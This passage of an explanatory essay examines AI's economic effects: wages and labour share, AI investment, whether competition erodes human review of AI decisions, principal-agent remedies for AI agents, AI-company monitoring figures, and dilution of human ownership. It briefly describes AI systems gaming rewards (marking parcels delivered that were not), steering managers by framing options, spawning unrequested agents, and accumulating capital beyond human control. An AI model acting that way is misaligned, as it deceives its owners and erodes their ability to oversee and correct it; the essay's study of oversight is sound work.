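That evidence comes from decades in which machines still needed people. In Autor and Kausik's own model, wages start to fall once the labour share drops below a certain level, and they are zero when the share is zero. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) has two thresholds for how easily AI can replace labour. AI reduces the labour share above the lower threshold, but it reduces wages only above the higher one. An economy could be between the two for years, with wages rising, before AI could replace labour easily enough to reduce them.

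Economists agree more about labour's share of income than about wages. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* lists half a dozen standard models in which this share falls towards zero once automation is sufficiently advanced. It compares people to Italians, who together earn less than the rest of the world combined. The main thing that could prevent this fall is people insisting on human workers even when machines are as good. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing.

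But good wages wouldn't restore workers' bargaining power. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, while in his AGI economy our absence would make no noticeable difference. Most income would go to whoever owned the computing power.

### Investment and AI research in 2026

Companies are investing as if they expected large returns. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the world's stock of computing power. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

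In the payback example, an owner who reinvested every dollar could double the number of AI workers every seven weeks at first. Chip production is growing much more slowly, so for now it limits how fast their number can grow.

Much of the money comes from a few companies. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would need savings, loans or new investors to cover the difference, and a few years of poor returns could slow construction.

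Sales have grown quickly too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. Todd adds that revenue probably understates AI's value to customers, because competition from open-source models keeps prices down. In the payback example, the same kind of competition cut the price of an hour's planning from $40 to $3.75.

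The best evidence that AI helps to produce better AI comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

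The estimate depends heavily on the method. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different ways of analysing the benchmarks and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which running a parcel company mostly doesn't have. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. This is the same competitive pressure as in the payback example, since information that would help the public judge the risk would also help rivals.

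In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### What could keep returns down

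Gondauri and Batiashvili conclude from official statistics and surveys that firms are adopting AI at an accelerating rate. But they point out that a firm may use AI tools without delegating any important decisions to them. For example, a parcel company whose planners use a chatbot to write emails still has to pay the planners.

Even a firm that delegates a lot to AI may see little change in its profits. If the parcel company and all its rivals halve their planning costs, competition will force them to pass most of the saving on to customers. Firms may also be paying now for gains that come later. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes the "productivity J-curve" of Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, in which a firm that adopts a major new technology first spends heavily on reorganising itself. The parcel company might need two years to organise its delivery records before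 an AI system could plan from them.

Other bottlenecks may last longer. A thousand AI planners can't deliver more parcels than the vans will hold. If planning makes up a fifth of the company's costs, free planning can cut costs by at most a fifth. Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes a similar point about AI research. If researchers spend half their time writing code, and every project also needs the work they do in the other half, then even instant coding can at most double their output. To more than double it, AI would have to do that other work too, as an AI worker would and a very good coding tool would not.

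When he worked at OpenAI, the economist Cunningham (2026) used to propose a test based on how much work firms send abroad. Firms can already hire people in other countries to work online, often for much less than they pay at home, yet they send only a small share of their work there. This suggests that cheap remote labour benefits firms less than the difference in wages implies, perhaps because much of the work depends on being there in person or knowing the business. AI workers would share some of these drawbacks at first, but they could spend a week reading every document the company has ever produced, which a contractor paid by the hour won't do.

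Forecasts vary widely because of these uncertainties. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several, ranging from a total gain of about 1.25% over ten years to growth of 30% a year, which would make the economy almost fourteen times larger in a decade. The low forecast is hard to reconcile with AI workers that can do whole jobs, while the high one requires the supply of chips, power and robots to keep up.

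Forecasts for jobs are less dramatic. Gondauri and Batiashvili cite a World Economic Forum projection in which many roles disappear by 2030 and many new ones appear. They think this looks more like a new division of tasks between people and machines than a simple loss of work. But the new roles would protect workers' bargaining power only while AI workers couldn't fill them too.

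## Does competition reward human oversight or remove it?

Suppose the parcel company employs 30 people to read its AI system's biggest decisions before they take effect. Their salaries and the delays they cause cost $10 million a year. They lower the yearly risk of a disaster from 2% to 1%. The disaster might be a faulty routing plan that leaves hospitals in several states without medicines. It would cost the company $500 million in damages and lost customers, and society $5 billion, including the company's loss.

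A firm that cares only about profit drops the review when

*G > Δp × L*

where *G* is the yearly gain from dropping it, *Δp* is the amount by which review lowers the yearly risk of a failure, and *L* is the firm's own loss if the failure happens. Here the review saves the company an average of 0.01 × $500 million = $5 million a year and costs $10 million, so the company drops it. Society would want to keep it, because 0.01 × $5 billion is $50 million. The two would disagree about any review that cost between $5 million and $50 million.

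A firm also can't lose more than it is worth. If the parcel company were worth $200 million and a court ordered it to pay the full $5 billion, it would go bankrupt and its shareholders would lose only their $200 million. The review would then be worth just $2 million a year to them. Even if the law made firms pay for all the harm they caused, the company would have to be worth at least $1 billion for the review to pay for itself.

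The directors would probably conclude from experience, wrongly, that the review was unnecessary. Without it, the chance of getting through ten years with no disaster is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, compared with about 90% with it. So a company that dropped the review would most likely save $100 million over the decade and have no disaster.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that poorly controlled AI is bad business therefore applies much better to frequent mistakes that the company pays for, such as lost parcels, than to rare disasters that mostly hurt strangers.

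### What rivals do to the calculation

Suppose two larger parcel companies each have $1.5 billion to lose. The review is worth $15 million a year to each company and costs $10 million, so without a rival each would keep it. But a company that drops its review can quote prices immediately, which wins it business worth $8 million a year in profit from the other. It also saves the $10 million, for a total gain of $18 million, so it drops the review. The other company can win the business back only by doing the same. The customers are then divided as before, and each company is $5 million a year worse off than if both had kept their reviewers.

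Buyers can make competition reward oversight instead. If hospitals would withdraw business worth $12 million a year when they learned that the reviewers were gone, dropping the review would leave the company $2 million worse off. But the hospitals would need to know whether anyone really reviews the decisions, and a manager's signature on each one is weak evidence of that.

### Who decides when nobody has time to check

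If a manager at the parcel company must approve 480 of the AI system's proposals in an eight-hour day, she has one minute for each. A proper check takes ten minutes, so she can check 48 and signs the other 432 on trust.

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever makes the choice in practice. This manager has formal authority over all 480 decisions but real authority over at most 48. In their model, the chance *E* that she can judge a proposal for herself is 0.1. If the system becomes twice as productive, *E* falls to 0.05, although her formal authority stays the same.

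The system also shapes the decisions she does check. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, says AI saves managers time by sorting incoming cases, proposing options, summarising long documents and letting managers test alternatives. Each of these also affects what the manager sees. If the system offers three options and leaves out the one that would suit the shareholders best, she can study all three carefully and still choose badly. Park concludes that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even when managers keep the final sign-off.

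She would do better to pick her 48 proposals at random than to check the ones the system marks as urgent. If five proposals a day are bad, and she recognises a bad one when she checks it, she has about a 41% chance of finding at least one on any day and a 93% chance over a five-day week. Random checks are therefore a good way to discover that a system often goes wrong, but they are unlikely to stop a single catastrophic proposal, which has a 90% chance of going unchecked.

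The AI system's vendor may hold some of the real authority, rather than the manager or the system itself. Park points out that the vendor sets a commercial model's limits during training, and that a customer can change the model's instructions but not those limits. On 20 business dilemmas, Park tested versions of an open model from before and after its developer trained it to follow values such as honesty and safety. After that training, the model was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. The vendor's limits could stop a company from removing a safeguard, but they also make some of the company's choices depend on people who don't work there.

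### When delegation is the better choice

An owner can gain from giving up a decision even when she knows her subordinate wants something different. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) compares an owner who lets a better-informed subordinate decide with one who asks his advice and then decides herself. Delegation is efficient when their preferences are close enough, and how close they must be depends on how much the owner knows.

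Suppose the right number of vans for a new city could be anything from 0 to 100, with every number equally likely. The AI system knows the right number but always wants 10 vans more. The harm from a mistake grows with its square, so being 20 vans out is four times as bad as being 10 out. The directors have three options:

- They can let the system decide. It always sends 10 vans too many, so the squared error is 100.
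- They can ignore the system and send 50 vans. The average squared error is 100² ÷ 12, or about 833.
- They can ask the system for advice and then decide. If they believed its number, it would add 10, and if they subtracted 10, it would add 20. The most they can reliably learn is whether the city needs more or fewer than 30 vans. They then send 65 or 15, and the average squared error is about 308.

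(The dividing line is 30 because the system would then want 40 vans, which is exactly halfway between 15 and 65, so it gains nothing by lying.)

Delegation is the best option here, and would remain so until the system sent about 29 vans too many. If the directors did their own research and learned that the right number was between 40 and 60, they should decide for themselves, because sending 50 would give an average squared error of only 33.

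As AI systems learn more than people can, sensible owners will therefore accept larger disagreements with them. Delegation can be good for the owner at every step. But in Dessein's model, the owner knows how far her subordinate's wishes differ from hers. The parcel company's directors can't tell whether they are accepting a bias of 10 vans or 60.

### Do the usual remedies work on an AI agent?

Economists call an owner's losses from the principal-agent problem agency costs. Jensen and Meckling (1976) divide them into the money she spends on monitoring, the money her subordinate spends on proving that he is trustworthy, and the losses from decisions that still go against her interests. She tries to minimize the total, so she tolerates bad decisions that would cost more to catch than to allow. For human subordinates, the main remedies are incentive pay, monitoring and limits on their authority.

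Incentive pay is the hardest method to transfer to AI. A depot manager who receives 5% of the profits has a reason to raise them, but an AI system doesn't need income to live on. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that economists' usual model, in which pay brings a subordinate's own interests into line with his employer's, doesn't fit AI agents. They see the problem as misalignment instead.

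An AI system's closest equivalent to pay is the reward its developer gives it during training. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) explains that a system can exploit loopholes in that reward. A system rewarded for every parcel marked "delivered" might learn to mark parcels that were still in the van. Human bonuses have a similar fault, because people who earn more for what their employer can measure tend to neglect what it can't. Park gives prudence, fairness and safety margins as examples of things that are hard to measure. Incentive pay still works on the company that sells the AI system. The parcel company could hold back a fifth of the seller's fee until the system's contracts had run for a year.

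Monitoring is in some ways easier with AI than with people. A company can record everything an AI agent does and give the same problem to a hundred copies of it to see how often they go wrong, which no employee would accept. The difficulty is the amount of work to check. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the company's figures on its own monitoring. In August 2026, Anthropic's AI agents made more than a billion decisions. A system that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. Another system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 of them each week, of which roughly 50, or one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer. People therefore see very little of the work, and the figures don't show how many harmful actions the automated checks missed.

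How easy the work is to check also matters. Tomašev and colleagues contrast mathematical proofs, which a computer can verify, with open-ended research, which needs either a trustworthy agent or expensive human supervision. For some high-stakes tasks, they think the cost of monitoring could make a human worker cheaper than an AI agent.

Limits on authority carry over best, since software can enforce them. Baum and colleagues give the example of a research leader whose AI agent handles dozens of emails an hour. They suggest that she set rules in advance about what the agent may decline, what it must keep confidential and when it must ask her, instead of approving every reply. She would then read its records and improve the rules.

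A human secretary would fill the gaps in those rules from years of office work, but the research leader has to spell out much of that knowledge for the agent. A series of permitted actions can also add up to harm. The parcel company's system might sign 300 leases, each within its spending limit, and leave the company dependent on one landlord. According to Tomašev and colleagues, agents that pass work to other agents create a further risk. If each one accepts any request that doesn't break an explicit rule, a small misunderstanding at the start can spread through many agents.

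Limits on authority cost money, just as reviewers do. A $50,000 cap on contracts will look expensive the first time the parcel company loses a $60,000 deal to a rival while its system waits for human approval.

### How much work AI companies have handed over

AI developers have some of the strongest reasons to delegate work to AI, since faster research helps them stay ahead of their rivals. But in August 2025, most staff at Anthropic said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work to Claude.

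Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counted lines that went into its working products and that its records could trace to Claude. People wrote less than 20%, because other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines. Anthropic executives' public estimates of 90% or more also cover scripts and experimental code.

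A person can let Claude write all the code and still decide what the code should do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

Another of Anthropic's measures comes closer to measuring real authority. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it can do most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise. According to IT之家, the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, chat messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude then studied how people and AI did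 each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation on a scale developed by Epoch AI. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the work entirely without people.

The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is striking, but the model rated its own work. "Supervise" could also mean anything from a careful check to a quick sign-off.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in a research project. It took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work so far and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated Claude's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. But when Anthropic repeated the test at 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well,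 Claude's suggestion won only about 20% of the time. People with good judgement still have something to add, although a firm can't always tell in advance when they will.

The situation at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is similar. Fortune (2026) reported that its AI agents produced more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved, so an agent that spends all night on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as one that spends the night making a discovery. By November, OpenAI's agents could finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but they failed 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run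 checks*). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still set research priorities and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system.

Delegation has also spread beyond programmers. The average lawyer or recruiter at OpenAI now produces more than 85% of their AI-generated text with the company's agent rather than its chatbot.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

Span of control is the number of workers one manager can supervise well. Tomašev and colleagues think it is crucial to find out how many AI agents an expert can oversee without tiring or missing too many errors. They expect the number to depend on the task, with fewer agents per person where mistakes would be serious.

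*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If that output doubled, reading it all would leave them no time to correct anything. Employees have responded by building tools that show them what their agents are doing and by monitoring the process as a whole.

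The six-to-one ratio shows how many agents the company found it worthwhile to run, not how many one person can supervise well. Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck, and Anthropic's programmers had the same problem by June, when Claude was producing code faster than people could review it. This bottleneck raises *G*, because each hour that finished work waits for a reviewer now holds up more output. Agents make supervision harder still when they delegate. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, notes that they can pass dozens of tasks to other agents, which the person in charge may never have instructed.

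### Could AI make oversight cheap enough to keep?

Firms have commercial reasons to keep control of their AI systems. A parcel company that can't redirect its AI system can't respond when a large customer changes its mind or a city closes its centre to vans. If its staff no longer understand the business, it also can't switch to another AI supplier, so the current one can raise its prices.

Some companies have become more cautious in public. In October 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that the company later described AI systems doing much of its research "in tandem" with people. OpenAI's leaders wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. The Decoder couldn't tell whether the reasons for the change were technical or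 social.

AI can also do some of the supervising, which changes the calculation at the start of this section. Suppose automated reviewers at the parcel company cost $1 million a year, compared with $10 million for the human team, and lower the risk of a disaster by half a percentage point, half as much as the human team does. They save the company an average of $2.5 million a year, which is more than they cost, so it keeps them. Society then gets half the protection the human team would provide, rather than none.

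Some evidence suggests that automated review works. At Anthropic, an AI reviewer reads every proposed change to the code. When the company tested it on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website. The company's engineers had missed all of those bugs.

AI agents have also done research on supervision itself. Anthropic gave a group of them the open problem of how a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, for what the weak supervisor could do alone, to 100%, for what the strong model could do after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

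Automated reviewers may share the faults of the systems they review. If a system makes 1,000 serious mistakes, and each of two reviewers misses 10% of them independently, about 10 get past both. If the reviewers are copies of one model and miss the same mistakes, 100 get past. A firm that buys its AI worker and its reviewer from the same developer may therefore get much less protection than it expects. It still needs someone to decide what the reviewer should look for.

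Leaders of AI companies don't seem confident that the market will preserve enough oversight. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits on how capable their models may become, and cross each limit only when they can monitor AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of Anthropic and wrote that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. According to Fortune, Pachocki also wants mandatory safety rules. Large companies can have selfish reasons to want rules, since rules may burden smaller rivals more. But if customers already paid enough for oversight, developers would have less need to agree on it with their competitors.

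### What each side would have to show

People who expect competition to preserve oversight need evidence that human reviewers still improve decisions as the number of decisions grows. They also need evidence that firms with real review keep their customers in markets where the law doesn't require it and failures mostly hurt third parties. A firm could test the first claim by hiding known errors among the AI system's proposals and counting how many its managers caught at 50 proposals a day and at 500.

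Those who expect competition to remove oversight would need to find firms that stopped reviewing dangerous decisions and then grew faster than more careful rivals. Figures for code or working hours aren't enough, since a firm may hand over a great deal of work and keep control of the decisions that matter. They would also have to show that the review had been worth its cost to society. At the prices used here, a $10 million review isn't worth its cost to society if it lowers the risk of a disaster by less than 0.2 percentage points.

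## Could people own the AI economy and still lose control of it?

Suppose the parcel company has replaced all its employees with an AI system. Profits have tripled, and the 5,000 shareholders collect the dividends. If every company did the same and people held all the shares, humanity would live as rentiers, on income from what it owned. People would lose their wages, but they could still vote directors out, sell shares in firms they disliked and spend money to protect their interests.

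AI researcher Beren Millidge considers this close to the best outcome for people, but he argues in a May 2024 essay that it wouldn't last in a competitive economy, even if people started with all the capital and everything stayed peaceful. People would probably grow richer while their share of the economy shrank.

Many people would also start with nothing. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel note that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% held no shares in 2022 (Trammell and Patel, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, December 2025).

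### How owners could lose their share

Before the Industrial Revolution, capital mostly meant farmland. Factories, canals and railways then earned far more, and the people who built them overtook the landowners. Millidge expects AI to create new forms of capital too, such as computing power and AI systems. Owners of the old forms may switch too slowly, because switching is costly and the new investments are hard to judge. Trammell and Patel give the example of an ordinary house in Kansas City, which isn't used to make chips, robots or electricity. Property makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. A retired driver with a $300,000 house and no shares could own a smaller fraction of the economy every year, even if the house kept its value.

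The usual remedy is an index fund, which buys a little of every large listed company. Millidge objects that most of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new firms, and no fund can buy a piece of every start-up. Trammell and Patel report that private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19% by 2025. They attribute the rise mainly to the growing importance of technology that firms keep secret. Small investors can't judge what such technology is worth, and publishing the details could destroy its value.

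Millidge adds that some new firms need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the shares. That was common in early industry. It would be harder at a firm that builds $35 billion data centres, but founders could still keep most of the shares in a firm that rents computing power by the hour.

Owners also lose value to the businesses that use their property. Suppose people own every data centre and charge one price for computing power. Three AI-run businesses could afford at most $4, $7 and $12 an hour.

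- At $4 all three rent, and the owners collect $12.
- At $7 two of them rent, and the owners collect $14.
- At $12 only one rents, and the owners collect $12.

The owners charge $7, so the most profitable business keeps $5 an hour. To collect everything, they would have to know the most each business could afford and charge it that amount, which economists call perfect price discrimination. Millidge thinks feudal landlords came close, because everyone knew roughly what a field would yield. But an industrialist who built a factory on the same field could tell what it would earn better than the landlord, who couldn't. AI agents that knew more than their investors would be in the industrialist's position, and in Millidge's account they could save and invest what they kept.

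Shareholders also know less than managers about the firms they own. Someone with small stakes in 3,000 companies has little reason to study any one of them, while each company's manager thinks about it all day. Millidge says investors can usually prevent only the worst abuses. He expects AI managers to widen the gap in knowledge, partly because they would work in new industries that investors barely understand. As with real authority inside firms, people could lose effective control of the economy while still owning 99% of it.

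### The arithmetic of dilution

Millidge also argues that if the original owners capture less than all of the new value, their share keeps falling. If they lose 1% in each round of growth, they have 0.99ⁿ of the economy after *n* rounds, or about half after 69. If they lose half of the new value each time, they have 0.5⁵, or about 3%, after five rounds. Millidge thinks established owners probably capture less than half of new value today, so he would expect something closer to the faster decline.

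These figures assume that each round creates so much wealth that the old wealth is negligible. If the economy only doubles in a round, half of the total is old wealth, which the owners keep. A 1% leak from the new half lowers their share by 0.5%, so the share takes about 138 rounds to halve. With a 50% leak, they still have about 24% after five rounds. The figures also assume that no wealth passes back from the newcomers to the original owners.

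Faster growth shortens each round. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, so 138 doublings would take more than 3,200 years. If it doubled every year, they would take 138 years.

People could fall behind even without a leak, simply by spending more. Suppose people own 99% of all capital and AI-run funds own the other 1%. Both earn 30% a year. People spend a third of their income, so their wealth grows by 20% a year, while the funds reinvest everything and grow by 30%. They are level when

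99 × 1.2ᵗ = 1 × 1.3ᵗ

which gives *t* = ln 99 ÷ ln(1.3 ÷ 1.2), or about 57 years. By then people would be more than 30,000 times as rich as when they started, and they would own half the economy.

| Share of income people spend | Growth of their wealth | Years until the funds catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% a year | 197 |
| 20% | 24% a year | 97 |
| One third | 20% a year | 57 |
| Half | 15% a year | 37 |

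If returns were only 3% and people still spent a third of their income, the funds would need about 471 years.

The calculation assumes that these rates hold for decades, that nobody taxes the funds, and that the funds never pay anything out. The most important assumption is that no person owns the funds. If the parcel company's shareholders owned them, this money would just be the part of their savings that they never spent.

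### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Millidge's historical example is the landowning aristocracy. It owned most of the capital and controlled the political system when the Industrial Revolution began, but within 100 to 200 years it was at best a minor player.

The British aristocracy's decline started late. Around the middle of the nineteenth century, most farmland still belonged to just a few thousand families, according to Macmillan's *The British Aristocracy*. The London Review of Books' review of David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* describes them as the richest and most powerful aristocracy in Europe in 1870, about a century after industrialisation began.

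Industry at first made their land more valuable. *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism* (Doepke and Zilibotti, 2008) cites figures showing that rents per acre tripled between 1790 and 1878, then fell by 27% by 1910, still more than twice their 1790 level. Another series, adjusted for inflation, shows a smaller rise and a sharper fall. Even while rents were rising fast, the new industrialists' wealth grew faster.

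Doepke and Zilibotti put this down largely to how the two groups saved and worked. Many landowners borrowed to pay for their way of life, and one observer claimed in 1847 that between half and two-thirds of English land was mortgaged. The law prevented the owners of most large estates from selling or dividing them. Landowners also bought few government bonds or East India Company shares, although they were far richer than the middle classes who did buy them. Landowners' younger sons stayed out of business too. Most Cambridge students came from landowning families, and in the records Doepke and Zilibotti use, no graduate entered business or banking between 1752 and 1849.

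The early industrialists lived modestly and reinvested most of their profits in their firms. They resemble the group that reinvests in the growth-rate calculation, and the landowners resemble the group that spends. Doepke and Zilibotti argue that families who live on rent teach their children to enjoy leisure, while families who depend on skilled work teach them patience. Many industrialists' grandchildren grew up rich and took on the landowners' habits, and their firms did worse.

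Records of what people left when they died give a different picture of the later decline. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) found that the average wealth of hereditary peers held up through the farming depression of the late nineteenth century and fell seriously only from the Second World War. By the 1980s it was recovering, and it reached Victorian levels after inflation, though not relative to the rest of the economy. The records understate peers' wealth because they leave out much of the land that families had tied up in legal settlements.

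In *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, Bond and Morton date the start of the decline to just after the First World War. They found no link between peers' wealth and the price of farmland. Peers' fortunes instead followed those of rich people in general, whose share of national wealth shrank over the twentieth century. Britain doubled its top rate of inheritance tax to 40% after the war and had raised it to 80% by 1950.

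British history therefore supports part of Millidge's argument. People who began with most of the capital fell behind newcomers who reinvested more, although most of the original owners stayed rich. But the largest losses came when governments taxed the rich, including the industrialists' heirs. Those losses are evidence about politics, and Millidge's arithmetic doesn't explain them.

### Who would receive the leaked value?

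The aristocrats also lost to other people, the mill owners, whereas an AI system that runs a mill may not be able to own anything. If it can't, the $5 an hour that the landlords fail to collect in the data-centre example would go to whoever owns the third business. People would still own everything, and dilution would only change which of them were rich.

Trammell and Patel think AI could reduce the shift of wealth from old fortunes to new ones. Today, founders and early employees take part of each generation's gains, so the biggest investors of the past don't get everything. If the founder were an AI system that an investor owned, the investor would also receive the founder's share, and could leave the system to his children.

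This depends on AI systems having no property of their own. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if the law let AI systems own capital, they would end up with all of it, because the best returns would go to systems pursuing those returns. He adds that without property rights they would find it very difficult to operate and trade. (Whether people would be safer if AI systems had such rights is a separate question, which depends on how those systems would treat people's property.)

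American law mostly keeps ownership with people and the organisations they control. Delaware's rule that company directors must be human is typical of American states, according to Fagan's *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026). Some states go further and declare that AI can't be a legal person. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). Tennessee's governor signed another in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). In March, Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2.

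As introduced, *Ohio House Bill 469* would also bar AI systems from serving as company officers or directors (Ohio General Assembly) and deny them the legal capacity to own or control property. By contrast, Delaware's draft law on artificial intelligence companies would let an AI system manage a company that owns property.

Company law may already have a gap. Fagan describes how a person could set up a limited liability company (LLC), sign an agreement requiring it to follow an AI system's decisions, and then resign as its only member. The company could hold property, and nobody would own the company. A model LLC law dissolves any company that has had no members for 90 days in a row, but Fagan notes that this rule isn't mandatory, so the founding agreement might be able to override it. He still thinks American law probably prohibits companies without human managers, although this route is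 more likely to work than the others he considers.

An AI system could also create new agents that nobody asked for. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody would own them. Fagan would give them to the original system's owner if anyone could trace them back to that system, and otherwise to the first person who gained access to them and took custody. If an agent wasn't worth catching, the government could offer a bounty. Under these rules, much of the value lost to unowned agents would return to people if someone could find the agents and take control of them.

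Millidge himself says there is little direct profit in building fully independent agents. The parcel company wants a system that plans its routes, and gains nothing if that system opens a bank account and invests for itself. He thinks such agents are more likely to come from mistakes, from hostile people, or from firms that grant a little more autonomy each year because it is profitable. He therefore wants laws requiring that people be able to check and control AI systems.

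Tax could provide a more direct motive. Fagan imagines a program that fills in people's tax returns and has no traceable owner. The government would struggle to tax the program's earnings, so the program could charge less than its rivals and take their customers. Cowen similarly argued that someone could program an AI agent to serve him, give up ownership of it and keep using its services without paying tax on it.

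People can also lose effective control of wealth without any change in ownership law. Nobody owns a charitable foundation the way shareholders own a company. American foundations usually have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but Trammell and Patel expect this rule to matter little when returns are high. With returns of 30%, a foundation that spent the minimum would grow by about 25% a year. If such foundations began with 1% of all capital, and other people's wealth grew by 20% a year, the foundations would hold half of all capital after about 113 years. Their trustees could all be human, but if they approved everything an AI manager proposed, as the parcel company's directors do, people's control of that half would be only formal.

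### Would shares of wealth freeze instead?

A different prediction is that AI would freeze everyone's share of wealth at its current level. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander discusses a version from the blog No Set Gauge. Once AI does all work, including starting companies, nobody can get ahead by working. Everyone can get about equally good AI investment advice, so everyone earns the same return. If one family starts with $1 billion and another with $100,000, and both fortunes grow by 20% a year, each is about 9,100 times larger after 50 years. The first family still has 10,000 times as much as the second.

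Trammell and Patel say inequality would settle down in this way only if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same share of income and earned the same return, and nobody suffered a shock such as a war or a reckless heir. Even then, they suggest, the Gini coefficient for income might be about 0.95, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has it all). The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

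They expect saving rates and returns to differ, because rich people tend to save more and can invest in private firms that are closed to everyone else. If the billion-dollar family's wealth grew by 25% a year and the other family's by 20%, the ratio between their fortunes would double about every 17 years. In the long run, almost everything would belong to the people who started out richest, saved the most and took the right amount of risk.

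| Prediction | Who can keep what AI earns? | Saving and returns | What happens to shares of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen shares | People only | The same for everyone | Each family keeps its share |
| Trammell and Patel | People only | Higher for the rich | A few families come to own almost everything |
| Millidge | People and independent AI agents | AI agents keep some new value and reinvest it | Humanity's share falls towards zero |

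Scott Alexander has doubts about the frozen version too. If a fortune is split equally among four children, and each of them does the same with four more, each grandchild inherits a sixteenth. He doubts this would end inequality, since some rich people would keep their fortunes whole. Saving could matter more. He imagines that everyone receives $50,000 a year from the government and investments grow a thousandfold in the first year. Someone who invests half of it has $25 million at the start of the second year, while a neighbour who spends it all has only the next payment.

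Ownership rules could also change the result. In some scenarios, everyone gets a claim to resources in space, and the wealthy then buy up those claims. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that this happens only if people are allowed to sell their claims, and that someone has to choose to allow it. The designers of any scheme that gives citizens a lasting stake in capital must also decide whether to let them sell it.

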